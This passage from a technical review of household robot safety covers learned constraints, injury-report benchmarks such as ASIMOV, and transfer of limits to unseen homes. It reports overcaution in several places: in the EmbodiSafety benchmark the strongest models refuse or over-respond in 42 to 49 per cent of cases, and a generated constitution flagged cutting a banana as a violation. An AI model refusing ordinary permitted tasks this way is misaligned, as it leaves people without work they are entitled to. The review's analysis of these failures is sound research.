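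The study didn't test missed warnings, which Gallego expects to be more harmful. In these tests, a program with access to the hidden score supplied the warnings. Missed warnings are likely in practice because a home robot would depend on a detector, and GPT-4o missed 28 per cent of the failures in FAER. The model also needed a good description of how each world worked. Without one, it couldn't find other routes, and the warnings didn't help. Similarly, a robot that plans only for its gripper can't learn to tuck in its elbow.

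### Near misses

If a robot's elbow passes a centimetre from a glass, nothing falls and the robot records a success. Detectors that label each run only as a success or a failure discard the evidence from near misses, even though near misses are probably much more common than breakages and do no damage.

The robot can recover some near misses by storing the smallest distance between its arm and each breakable object on every run. A run with a 1-centimetre gap would count as a warning even though it ended well. This works only for objects the robot knew about, so if a glass stood behind the arm, out of view of its cameras, the robot will record no near miss.

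*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) proposes prioritizing near misses, failures and successful recoveries when deciding which experiences to keep. Each record would include what the robot assumed, what happened, how confident it was and where the information came from. For the glass, a later check could then distinguish a measured gap from one that a model estimated.

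### Rules that pile up

A robot that writes a rule after every mishap will end up with duplicates and contradictions. One rule may require it to raise its elbow near glasses, and another to keep its arm low under the wall cupboard. If a glass stands under the cupboard, there may be no movement that satisfies both. Comparing every pair of rules takes 66 checks for 12 rules but 3,003 for 78, which is one reason to condense episodes as Zhao and colleagues do.

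*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) uses a language model called the Memory Curator to merge duplicate lessons and deal with contradictions. The model's input includes how often the system retrieved each lesson and how often the attempt then succeeded.

Those counts suit lessons about how to grasp a cup, but they could be misleading for safety rules. The elbow rule doesn't help the robot put plates in the rack, and may slow it down. If it prevents one breakage a year, its success count will look no better than that of a useless rule. A curator that keeps whatever improves task success might delete the elbow rule. Safety rules therefore need a separate record of the harm each one is meant to prevent.

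A person can edit the written rules. *Teach and Grow* (2026) describes a robot memory in which an operator can correct a rule that generalises too far or forbid a way of recovering from a failure. For example, a householder could add that the 5-centimetre margin doesn't apply to plastic tumblers.

Deciding when to retire a rule is harder. A year without broken glasses doesn't show that the elbow rule is unnecessary, because the rule may be the reason nothing broke. The robot needs evidence that the original cause is gone, such as a new arm whose elbow can't reach the worktop. It can then replay the old accident with the rule turned off before retiring it.

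## Learning rules from accident and injury records

Household robots have few accidents of their own to learn from, but people often get hurt at home, and hospitals record how. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) cite 62 million injuries and nearly a quarter of a million preventable deaths in the United States in 2023. More than half of such deaths typically happen at home. They argue that waiting for robots to cause enough accidents to study would do great harm to people and yield little data. Some researchers therefore start from records of how people have already been hurt.

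### From hospital reports to questions

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces the ASIMOV datasets, built partly from injury reports that a US system collects from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals. The reports are very short. One records only that a 56-year-old woman cut her finger while cleaning kitchen tongs.

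The team gave 338,265 cases from 2023 to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model. For each case, the model wrote scenes from the viewpoint of the injured person or a bystander, and added actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one scene, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, a slicer with a fixed blade, and the question is whether the instruction to forget the guard is undesirable. To make some questions harder, a model added a detail to the scene that should reverse the answer.

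A second dataset started from pictures of ordinary homes and offices, taken by robots and by people wearing cameras. Gemini proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator applied it to the picture. Gemini then wrote instructions for the new scene and rules to prevent bad outcomes.

The training data contain about 362,000 injury scenes with 2.3 million instructions, and 11,080 edited images with 288,000 instructions. They also include sets of ethical dilemmas. People labelled only 1,140 questions, 163 of them about injuries.

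### Rules written by a model

One of Gemini's rules was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being. A program assembled such rules into a list, which the team calls a constitution. It went through the rules one at a time and added each one only if the list didn't already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict with the others.

All the generated robot rules came from the edited images, and the injury reports supplied only questions for testing those rules. ASIMOV is therefore evidence that rules written for invented scenes can help a model judge real kinds of injury. It doesn't show whether a robot could learn its rules from the injury reports themselves.

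In the tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro read a constitution and judged whether each instruction violated it. The alignment rate is the share of its judgements that matched the human labels. In a second version, the prompt told the model to swap good and bad but still obey the constitution.

| Rules | Injury questions | All questions | All questions, good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 83.6% | 33.6% |
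| Asimov's Three Laws | 87.6% | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Nine principles from Anthropic | 90.9% | 86.4% | 69.8% |
| Six generated rules | 94.7% | not listed | not listed |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | not listed | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Sermanet and colleagues' headline figure of 84.3 per cent is the average of the last two numbers in the bottom row. Most of the gain over having no rules comes from the swapped test, where the model without rules had no instruction to follow ordinary values. The gain in the ordinary test was only 4.1 points, and the three words "Do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent there, so a long list of rules adds little when a model can already identify what is dangerous.

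The result on injuries is also less certain than it looks. With 163 labels, a five-point difference is about eight answers, and chance alone typically moves a score near 90 per cent by two or three points. Gemini scored lower on these questions with the Three Laws, but GPT-4 Turbo scored higher, rising from 90.6 to 92.0 per cent.

### Amendment by counterexample

Rules written for one scene are often too specific. Sermanet and colleagues had a language model repair them in a loop:

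1. The model invents a case in which following the rule leads to a bad result.
2. It amends the rule to handle that case.
3. It repeats both steps until it finds no further case.

Asimov's First Law forbids injuring a human being. The counterexample was life-saving surgery, and the amendment allowed an injury that minimises harm overall. After about ten rounds of counterexamples and amendments, rules tended to become general and wordy.

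Five rounds of revision raised the ordinary score of one 32-rule constitution from 79.1 to 86.7 per cent, but the text grew from about 3,000 characters to 34,000. Ten rounds lowered the score of the Three Laws from 85.1 to 81.5 per cent.

The loop can also turn a safety constraint into a preference by adding exceptions. Suppose a robot starts with the rule "never carry a full cup over a laptop". A model might generate the objection that a child is grabbing at the hot tea and the only way to move it out of reach is across the laptop. An exception for preventing injuries is reasonable, but if the next exception is for a guest in a hurry, the rule has become a preference. The human labels don't prevent this, because they record whether an action is desirable, which the team defines to include preferences as well as safety.

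Some generated rules were wrong for most homes, such as one that barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana as a violation because its constitution protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues therefore want people to review and edit every constitution before a robot uses it.

### Later versions and current scores

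Jindal and colleagues' ASIMOV-2.0 has 319 text scenes and 287 generated videos based on hospital reports, plus 164 images that test whether models obey limits such as the heaviest object a robot may lift. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the likely injury from a written scene 92.3 per cent of the time on average. The best models scored only 74 per cent at judging how an action would change the risk. On the images, models broke the stated limit in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases.

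Models also had to identify, from the videos, the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury, which is roughly when the scene enters the unsafe set. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates were off by 0.75 seconds on average, about as long as the water-carrying arm described earlier took to stop. A robot relying on these estimates could easily begin to act too late.

Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, report that this newer model outperforms Gemini 3.0 Flash at recognising risks based on injury reports, by 6 per cent on text and 10 per cent on video. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands to a robot's controls and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The model card for the newest reasoning model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics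 ER 2* (2026), still forbids its use in safety-critical work.

On a separate benchmark, *EmbodiSafety* (2026), the strongest models now err mostly by being too cautious. In its single-scene test, Claude Opus 5.5 had a harm rate of zero and an over-response rate of 49 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's rates were 0.4 and 42 per cent.

### Records with a trigger, a consequence and a limit

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAT*, turn each document they use into "risk memories", structured entries with four parts. For one kitchen accident, these are:

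- **Trigger:** someone puts frozen or wet food into uncovered hot oil.
- **Consequence:** the oil splatters violently and may catch fire.
- **Prevention:** thaw and dry the food, lower it in slowly, and keep flammable things away.
- **Source:** the report or manual that supports the other three parts.

The prevention entry is already close to a constraint. Part of it could be written in temporal logic as G( food enters hot oil → food dry ). ICAT reverses the advice in these entries to produce dangerous instructions, then tests whether video generators, which some researchers use as simulators for robots, predict the accidents.

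Video generators mostly fail to show accidents correctly. On 909 cases from homes, laboratories and factories, the best of six generators showed the right starting scene, action and outcome in 13.3 per cent of cases, even with eight attempts at each. Four of the six got no case fully right. A robot that practised in such a simulator might see frozen food cook in hot oil without an accident. ASIMOV-2.0's accident videos come from an earlier version of the best generator. People removed the unrealistic videos, but the accidents that remain may be the ones easiest to generate.

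Of ICAT's 350 risk memories, 308 came from standards and safety guidance and only 42 from incident reports. Guidance documents yielded about five memories each on average, and incident sources about 1.6. Lai and colleagues added guidance partly because incident reports are sparse and leave out common risks that people seldom report. The ratio reflects their choice of sources, so it doesn't measure how many accidents are on record. Hospitals produce hundreds of thousands of reports a year, but records that connect a cause to a remedy are scarce. The report on the kitchen tongs, for example, doesn't include how the woman held them or what would have prevented the cut.

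Even a language model that reads accident reports well won't supply what they leave out. *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025) reviews work in which language models sorted construction accident reports by cause and severity, and warns that ambiguous reports can undermine the results.

Written safety guidance can supply many of the rules that a robot might otherwise learn from accident records. In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026), a language model turned 20 written principles into rules that a program can check. About 80 per cent of the 388 hidden risks in a benchmark fell under at least one rule, although a rule that applies to a risk doesn't necessarily prevent the accident. But a robot that learns from guidance learns only the limits that somebody has already written down, so it needs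 another source for the unwritten ones.

### Injuries without exposures

An injury record counts the times something went wrong, but not the times somebody did the same thing safely. Suppose the people in a town use kitchen knives and unguarded mandolines as follows in one year.

| | Kitchen knife | Mandoline without guard |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Injuries on record | 20 | 5 |
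| Recorded injuries per 100,000 uses | 2 | 100 |

A robot that sees only the middle row will conclude that knives are four times as dangerous. Per use, the mandoline is 50 times as dangerous. The robot needs the probability of an injury given the action, and the records contain only the share of injuries that involved the action. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(injury | action) = P(action | injury) × P(injury) / P(action)

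Hospitals don't record how often people perform an action, whether or not it injures them. Sermanet and colleagues made the mix of injury types in their data more varied, but this doesn't provide those frequencies. The safe actions in their questions don't provide them either, because a model invented those actions. Injury records are therefore of little use for correcting excessive caution, the error that the strongest models now make most often.

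Under-reporting distorts the figures further. If people treat nine out of ten knife cuts at home but go to hospital with every mandoline cut, the true number of knife injuries is 200, and the mandoline is only five times as dangerous per use. The records also leave out near misses, which would help to show how close to the blade a hand can safely come.

Hospital records also cover only physical injuries to people, so they include a child scalded by tea but not a laptop ruined by it. Some of the lessons don't apply to robots. For example, a steel gripper doesn't need the guard that protects a person's fingers on a mandoline.

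Other harms are specific to robots. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) gives the example of a rubbish-collecting robot that takes away somebody's medical supplies, which a person tidying up would seldom do, or knocks over a charcoal grill and scatters the embers. Collections of household hazards hardly cover such cases. *TSHA* (2026), a hazard-recognition benchmark, has 1,811 items about fire and heat but only three about collisions with robots or other moving devices.

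### Records of robot accidents

Public records of robot accidents come mostly from industry. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) searched the US workplace safety regulator's list of accidents since 1984 for the word "robot" and found 43 accidents, all with injuries and 29 fatal. It is unlikely that two-thirds of all robot accidents are fatal, so the list is probably missing most of the minor ones. It also misses deaths, since another US agency counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, more than twice as many in a shorter period.

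The paper lists only one known accident outside industry, in which a security robot in a shopping mall bruised a child's leg. It became public because the national press reported it. These counts are at least six years old and contain almost nothing about homes.

A more useful record would add several things to ICAT's four parts. For a robot that spilled tea on a laptop, it might contain:

- **The robot's state:** its speed, load, planned path and stopping distance, so that another robot can work out its own unsafe set.
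- **The limit in force:** which constraint the robot was checking, and whether the constraint was wrong or the robot misjudged the scene.
- **Severity and avoidability:** what the spill damaged, whether anyone was in reach of the hot tea, and whether they could have moved away.
- **Exposure:** for example, 1,200 trips with a full cup that year, 40 of them within 20 centimetres of a laptop.
- **Near misses:** how many of those 40 trips ended in a sudden stop or a push from a person.

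With the last two entries, a learner can compare the spill with similar trips that ended well. But if a robot makes five trips a day and spills tea once in 10,000 trips, a household will wait about five and a half years for its first spill record. Two thousand households that pooled their records would get about one a day.

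## Whether learned constraints hold in unseen homes

A robot that has learned to keep tea away from the laptop in one home may later work in another home with a different laptop, table and route. Whether the constraint still works there depends first on which features the robot used to represent it.

### One constraint stored in three ways

The robot could store the limit on carrying hot tea over a laptop in any of these forms:

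- **Room coordinates:** a full cup must not enter the rectangle from x = 1.2 to 1.6 metres and y = 0.4 to 0.8 metres on the floor plan.
- **A relation between objects:** a container of hot liquid must stay at least 10 centimetres, measured horizontally, from any electronic device.
- **A region in an embedding:** an embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, here a vision-language model, computes from an image so that similar images get similar lists. The robot must avoid any state whose embedding z is too close to z*, the embedding of a picture of tea over a laptop. The rule might be cos(z, z*) ≤ 0.9, where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction.

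| Change | Room coordinates | Relation | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop moves | The robot avoids an empty patch and may cross the laptop | The limit moves with the laptop | The limit may still apply, but the new background also changes z |
| A tablet appears | No protection | Protection if the robot classes it as electronic | Protection if its image happens to be similar enough |
| Perception errs | A position error shifts the rectangle | A position error shifts the limit, and a wrong label removes it | z changes by an unknown amount, and the cause is hard to trace |

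Embeddings need no list of object types, but similar images are not always similarly dangerous. A full cup over a laptop looks more like an empty cup over a laptop than a full cup over a games console, although the two full cups pose the more similar danger. *AnySafe*, which specifies a constraint with an example image, reports this mismatch when similarity is measured using raw embeddings from DINO, a model trained only on images. In one of its tests, the example image showed an object between two positions that earlier filters had learned to treat as failures. The adaptable filter marked the new position as unsafe, but none of three fixed filters did.

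Tabbara and colleagues tested their language-conditioned filter on blocks in colours absent from its training data. In the three-block task, it transferred best when only the colours changed. They point out that the underlying vision-language model's own, much larger training set probably included similar scenes. Good results on "unseen" objects may therefore come more from that model than from the constraints the filter learned.

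### Keypoints found in video

Someone has to choose the objects and distances in a relation, or a program has to find them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, find them in video from a camera that also measures depth. Their method, Keypoint Constraint Learning, has four steps:

1. One vision model outlines the objects in the first frame, and another computes an embedding for each part of the image. The program groups similar pixels within each outline and picks one from each group as a keypoint, such as a point on a cup's rim.
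2. A tracker follows the keypoints through the video, and the depth measurements turn them into positions in space.
3. A neural network learns how the keypoints move in response to the robot's actions.
4. A program based on the KKT conditions finds the limits that would make the demonstrated motion locally optimal.

A distance limit has the form

ρ − ‖p − c‖² ≤ 0

where p is a keypoint on the moving object, c is the centre of another object and √ρ is the learned clearance. A second form limits tilt, using the line between two keypoints on the cup. The program considers many pairs at once. It drops a pair if the demonstrations never touch its limit, or if loosening the limit barely affects how well the conditions fit.

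In two of the tests below, a robot arm had to carry a cup around an obstacle while keeping the cup's tilt within 30 degrees.

| Task | Planning trials | Error in clearance | Runs that avoided the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, simulated | 1,000 | 1.1 cm | 100% |
| Car, physical | 5 | 2.1 cm | 100% |
| Arm with cup, simulated | 1,000 | 3.0 cm | 100% |
| Arm with cup, physical | 5 | 4.5 cm | 100% |
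| Rope, simulated | 100 | 3.2 cm | 92% |
| Rope, physical | 6 | 2.9 cm | 100% |

A competing method that learned an objective from the same keypoints, but no hard limit, avoided the obstacle in only 7.0 per cent of the simulated car runs and 2.1 per cent of the arm runs. When a vision-language model proposed the constraints instead, the car avoided the obstacle in 60.8 per cent of runs and the arm in 97.7 per cent. Qiu and colleagues also learned constraints from videos of people pouring from a mug and putting a hammer on a shelf. The arm then completed all five trials of each task from new starting positions.

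Perception errors degrade the constraint gradually. In the car task, random errors of 1 centimetre in each keypoint coordinate produced a clearance error of about 1.5 centimetres, and errors of 5 centimetres produced a clearance error of 7.4 centimetres. An error of 7.4 centimetres would make a 10-centimetre limit around a laptop nearly useless. Missing data had less effect. When the researchers removed half of the observations at random and interpolated to fill the gaps, the learned clearance changed by less than a centimetre.

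They also prove a bound that converts perception errors into an extra margin. If the keypoint and the object's centre may each be off by up to 5 millimetres, the distance between them may be off by up to 1 centimetre. In the rope task, errors of up to this size changed the learned clearance only from 38.2 to 38.0 centimetres. Adding the margin from the bound, which they calculated partly with illustrative values for errors in the motion model, raised the clearance to 39.3 centimetres.

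These tests changed where the motion started, but not the objects or the room. A keypoint limit should still hold if the laptop is moved, because the keypoint c moves with it. The limit is less likely to hold if a different object replaces the laptop. Suppose the robot learned to stay 40 centimetres from the centre of a laptop 34 centimetres wide, which leaves 23 centimetres beyond its side edge. The end of an electric piano a metre wide is 50 centimetres from its centre, so the same limit would let the robot carry tea over the end keys. The limit also applies to only one pair of tracked objects. It does not record that c belongs to an electronic device, so nothing would lead the robot to apply it to a second laptop.

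### Tags and predicates

Tags supply the missing category. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, whose rules came from written principles rather than demonstrations, describes a room as a graph. Each object has fixed tags, such as "flammable" or "heat source", and changing states, such as "hot", "open" or "switched on". Three predicates connect objects: inside, on top of and next to. One rule forbids

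next to(flammable object, heat source)

and covers a tea towel by a hob as well as a paper bag by a toaster, provided the objects have the right tags. Some rules also require a planned action. A dusty plate, for example, triggers a rule only when the robot is about to put food on it.

The system looks for exact matches between these rules and the graph. When the researchers had it search instead for rules whose embeddings resembled that of a description of the whole scene, the share of simulated household tasks completed with every risk handled fell from 48.7 to 24.0 per cent. They attribute the drop to irrelevant detail in the descriptions. This supports using tags rather than whole-scene embeddings, though an embedding of just the cup and its surroundings might do better.

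With exact matching, the rule never applies if the vision-language model that maintains the graph fails to tag the tea towel as flammable, whereas a small error in a keypoint only shifts a boundary. The vocabulary is also narrow. The model is allowed to record two objects as next to each other only when they share a support and touch or nearly touch, so a cup held above a laptop matches none of the three predicates. Someone would have to add "above" before the robot could represent the tea limit.

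The system's rules do not cover about a fifth of the risks in the benchmark. Performance also depends on the planner. With GPT-4o as the planner, the share of tasks completed safely rose from 35.3 to 66.2 per cent, which still left about a third that were not.

In a separate experiment, the system revised its advice on handling each hazard over 60 training episodes, and the researchers tested it on 90 others. Safe completions rose from 20.0 to 42.2 per cent. The test episodes were new to the robot, but the researchers split the data by episode, so the same simulated rooms could appear in both training and testing.

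### Features that people teach

Neither keypoints nor tags help if the robot has no feature for the relevant property. As described earlier, a robot can detect this when none of its features explains a person's push. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot then asks the person to teach it the missing feature.

To teach distance from a laptop, the person puts the robot's hand above the laptop and guides it outwards until they are comfortable with the distance. This movement is called a feature trace. The feature φ should be close to 1 at the start and 0 at the end, and should fall along the way. A neural network learns φ from pairs of states, using

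P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / ( exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)) )

Each state in a trace should rank above every later state, so a trace of 39 states, the average length in one experiment, gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons. This is why a few traces are enough to learn a feature that would otherwise require hundreds of numerical ratings.

The team taught a physical robot arm six features and checked each at 10,000 positions, many far from the traces. One test put the laptop where it had not been during teaching. Most of the learned features closely resembled the intended ones, and the weakest was a feature for the space between two objects. In three tasks with one unknown feature each, the rewards built from these features were closer to the true rewards than those a neural network learned directly from demonstrations.

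However, the network learned poorly when it received positions and orientations together, because it picked up accidental correlations between them. The researchers therefore gave it only one or the other. The same problem would affect a household limit that depends on both where a cup is and how far it tilts.

Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator. Their features were much closer to an expert's than to random ones, but all 12 had a technical background and the researchers had told them what to teach. In a follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) had people teach every feature from scratch. This usually worked better than learning from demonstrations alone, though the results were less clear when novices taught the features.

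The robot uses φ in its reward, so it learns a preference. It could turn this into a constraint by forbidding every state where φ exceeds a small value, because each trace ends where the person began to feel comfortable. But Bobu and colleagues expect people to find it cumbersome to teach sharp limits with traces, and comfort may reflect taste as well as safety.

### Keeping the old task out of the constraint

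Even with suitable features, a learned constraint can include parts of the task it was learned from. If the task involved a sofa that always stood by the window, the learner may treat moving away from the window as slightly unsafe. This does no harm until the robot works in a home where the sofa is across the room from the window.

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, try to remove such leftovers. They first learn an overall reward r that explains the demonstrations, and then split it into two parts:

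r = r_task + r_constraint

The first part may use only features that the researchers have linked to the task, such as the positions of a tray and its destination. The program makes this part explain as much of the behaviour as possible by keeping the policy that the part produces close to the policy for r. Whatever this part can't explain becomes the constraint cost. In a new task, the robot combines this cost with a new task reward, and the cost may not exceed the highest found in any demonstration.

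In the main test, which resembled carrying tea, a simulated tray had to move an object without tilting it by more than 15 degrees. The learner received 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and was then tested in 6,000 settings, half of them with random start and goal positions, using three types of object. Success rates with the two new objects reached 89.1 per cent, up to 72 per cent above the next best method. Several competitors did about as well when the start and goal resembled the demonstrations but failed much more often with new objects, so a test that only changed the positions slightly would have missed the difference.

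On a physical arm, the method learned from 16 demonstrations with the bar, and the arm then carried a T-shaped object without large tilts. The tray and surroundings stayed the same.

The split depends on the list of task features, so the method learns any motive missing from the list, such as the view in the earlier example, as part of the constraint. It also enforces the cost through an adjustable penalty, which doesn't guarantee a hard limit.

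### When theory guarantees a safe transfer

Yue and colleagues proved that a learned hard constraint can keep a robot safe in a new environment where a learned penalty fails. Lindner and colleagues show that ordinary reward learning can fail even when the environment stays the same. In some tasks, any reward it could infer from a safe demonstration may lead to an unsafe policy.

The guarantee for constraints has several conditions:

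- The limit must be hard. If the robot has a budget for violations, a change in the environment can offset the learned cost.
- Both environments must have the same set of states and actions.
- The guarantee covers only state-action pairs that are forbidden in both environments.
- Each pair must also have been tempting in both, meaning that the forbidden action would have earned more reward than the expert's choice.

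The second and third conditions show why the choice of features matters. Suppose each state is a square on the floor plan, and the laptop is in square (3, 4) in the first home and square (5, 4) in the second. The homes have no forbidden pair in common, so the guarantee covers nothing. If each state instead records the distance between a full cup and the nearest electronic device, the same states are forbidden in both homes.

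The fourth condition excludes hazards that were never on a demonstrator's direct route. In the earlier example, the power strip lay behind the sofa, where nobody had a reason to walk. If the direct route in the next home crosses a power strip, the demonstrations from the first home won't have taught the robot to avoid it, regardless of which features it uses.

A second theorem limits how much needless caution transfers with the constraint. It takes the best policy under the true constraint and measures how far that policy falls short when the learned cost evaluates it in the new environment. A large gap means that the cost penalises harmless actions. The gap is at most

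ε = (2/η) × max{ d² sin²(θ) / 2, 2ε₁/σ }

Here d measures the error in the learned cost, and θ measures how much the effects of actions differ between the two environments. ε₁ is an upper bound on the gap when the reward changes but the effects of actions do not, and η and σ are constants of the problem. If actions have identical effects in both environments, θ is 0 and only the second term remains. The theorem assumes that the true constraint is the same in both environments and that every policy visits each permitted state with some minimum frequency. A home with a locked study or an unused guest room violates the second assumption.

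Their grid-world tests changed the reward and the amount of random movement, so they support the result for a new task on a familiar floor plan. They don't test whether a constraint still holds when the furniture changes. Using a different robot adds another complication because the learned margin may include the old robot's braking distance, as Qadri and colleagues showed.

### Missed properties and old evidence

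A transferred constraint can be correct and still fail because the robot misreads the new home. Tsai and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. In their example, a lamp's cord is caught on a pitcher, and the robot recognises the lamp and the pitcher but misses the connection between them. Better object labels wouldn't help, because the danger comes from how the cord runs. They propose that the robot look from another angle when an uncertain fact could change which action is safe, and leave the lamp alone if it still can't tell.

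In their other example, the robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, and someone interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later it has to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so no feature computed from the current image can show whether it still holds paint, and the robot's record may list the cleaning step as complete. Tsai and colleagues would keep the restriction on the cloth until the robot has checked that same cloth or an authorised person lifts the restriction.

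Both examples are thought experiments, but the safety-memory system gives some evidence that history matters. Normally it updates its graph only around the objects involved in the latest or next action. When it rebuilt the whole graph from the current images at every step, the share of lasting hazards it dealt with fell from 89.4 to 72.3 per cent, partly because a running tap disappeared from the graph once it was out of view. However, keeping old entries can leave the graph out of date, since it will still list the tap as running if a family member turns it off while the robot is in another room.

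### A fair test

To test whether constraints transfer between homes, researchers would have to put all recordings from each home in either the training set or the test set. If they divide 1,000 recordings from 20 homes at random, nearly every test recording will show a laptop, table and family that also appear in the training recordings. The test homes should also contain types of objects absent from training, and researchers should not adjust thresholds after seeing the test results.

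The number of homes then matters more than the number of recordings. If a robot makes no serious error in any of n randomly chosen homes, the share of all homes where it would make one could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95 per cent confidence. For 10 homes this is 26 per cent, and for 60 homes it is about 5 per cent. Longer visits make the result for each home more reliable, but they don't lower these figures. Researchers should also report the worst home, since an average miss rate of 2 per cent over 20 homes could mean 40 per cent in one and none in the rest.

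A test in unseen homes has to count missed hazards and needless refusals separately. *From Words to Safety* (2025), which tests spoken limits for mobile robots, offers a way to classify the refusals. It separates runs that time out because perception made the forbidden area too large from runs in which the safety filter kept overriding the robot even though a safe path existed. This shows whether perception or the filter needs improvement.

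Pairs of nearly identical scenes can show whether the robot responds to the right property. Tsai and colleagues suggest rerouting the cord while the lamp and pitcher stay in place, or presenting the same cloth after different cleaning histories and measuring how much washable paint the cloth leaves on white fabric. For a robot carrying tea, the pairs could include a full and an empty cup, or a laptop and a book of the same size. If the robot detours around both the laptop and the book, it has learned to avoid flat rectangular objects rather than laptops specifically.

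Tests in unseen homes should include a comparison robot that uses a vision-language model and no demonstrations. If it avoids as many hazards as the robot with constraints learned in the first homes, those constraints did not improve hazard avoidance.

Two papers have used parts of this design. *CrossSafe* (2026) trained a safety filter on four types of robot and tested it on a fifth, repeating this until each type had been left out once. The same procedure would work with homes. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) comes closer to the question. It trained a model to select which of 93 written safety rules apply to a task in a described scene, using 50 scenes for training and 50 new ones for testing, with three versions of the task in each. The model beat a search by text similarity on all four measures when both selected the same number of rules, but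 it still missed many rules that applied. Because the rules were already written, the experiment tested only whether the model had learned when to apply them.

No known study has learned constraints in some real homes and tested them in others. A first study might not need a robot in the test homes. Researchers could film each home, ask residents to mark which routes and actions are unacceptable, and compare their answers with what the learned constraint forbids. Residents would have to do the marking because some limits differ between households. Before a robot carried anything hot, researchers could count how often the constraint allows unacceptable routes or actions and how often it forbids acceptable ones, though this would not measure spills or collisions.

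## When the people in a home disagree about what is safe

Suppose a family has recorded ten trips with hot tea from the kitchen to the sofa. The short route crosses a playroom where a toddler often sits on the floor. Eight of the trips go through the hall instead, and two cross the playroom. Whether the robot should treat the playroom as off limits depends on why those two trips crossed it.

If the people who crossed did not know that the toddler had learned to stand up and grab things, or were looking at their phones, the robot should keep the constraint and disregard the two trips. If the toddler was at nursery that day, the robot should add a condition to the constraint. Such facts also differ between homes, since a knife with peanut butter on it is dangerous mainly where somebody has a nut allergy. The people in the home really disagree about what is safe only if those who crossed knew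 the risk and accepted it when the others would not, and further observation will not settle that disagreement.

### What happens when the robot pools the trips

As before, let the short route take 4 steps and the long one 6, so that without a constraint a person takes the long route with probability 0.119. Under Scobee and Sastry's likelihood model, the ten trips have these probabilities:

- No constraint: 0.119⁸ × 0.881² ≈ 0.00000003
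- Playroom forbidden: 1⁸ × 0² = 0

Maximum likelihood therefore drops the constraint, even though the model without it predicts about nine crossings and only two occurred. It would still drop the constraint if there were 998 detours and two crossings.

One remedy is to allow for noise by assuming that people ignore the constraint with probability ε on each trip. A detour then has probability (1 − ε) + 0.119ε and a crossing has probability 0.881ε. With ε = 0.1, the ten trips favour the constraint by a factor of about 117,000. If five of the ten had been crossings, they would favour no constraint by a factor of about 4. The allowance works when lapses are rare, but it treats every crossing as a lapse. If most of the family are careless, the robot will learn from them that the playroom is safe.

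A soft constraint instead limits how often violations happen on average. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) introduces a method for learning these limits, but leaves learning from several experts to future work. The tightest limit that fits the ten trips is 0.2 crossings per trip, which would let the robot carry hot tea past the toddler on one trip in five.

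### Groups with their own constraints

The robot can also stop assuming that everyone obeys the same limits. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, sort unlabelled demonstrations into groups and learn a constraint for each group. Someone chooses the number of groups beforehand, and the algorithm then repeats four steps:

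1. Each group has its own policy, which generates runs. A density model learns from these runs how often each group z visits each state and action, p(s, a | z).
2. The program assigns each demonstration to the group with the largest Σ log p(s, a | z), summed over the whole trip.
3. It updates each group's constraint network much as Malik and colleagues do, using only that group's demonstrations and runs.
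4. It retrains each policy under its own constraint, with a bonus for behaving like its own group and unlike the others.

Using the whole trip matters because two groups can behave identically at many points. Suppose the first group's model gives each playroom step a probability of 0.001, the second group's gives it 0.05, and the two models give equal probabilities to all other steps. A trip with three playroom steps is then 50³, or 125,000, times as probable under the second group's model.

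In four small grid worlds with two or three kinds of demonstrator, this method recovered the different kinds of constraint, while methods without grouping recovered only one. The team also tested two types of simulated robot, which moved in opposite directions under opposite limits. The table shows the share of runs in which each type broke its limit.

| Robot | One constraint for both types | Separate constraints |
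|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
| Ant | 0% / 67% | 0% / 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% / 100% | 55% / 28% |
| Walker | 100% / 100% | 31% / 25% |

Separate constraints helped every robot, but two of the four still broke their limits often. The method also recovered after the researchers put 20 per cent of the demonstrations in the wrong group during the first round. In a preliminary test with motorway data, it sorted cars into those that kept at least 20 metres from other cars and those that kept at least 40.

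These groups differed much more clearly than relatives who agree about almost everything except the playroom. Even a perfect split leaves the robot with one constraint that forbids the playroom and another that allows it. The split doesn't show whether the group that allows it is careless or better informed, or which constraint the robot should obey.

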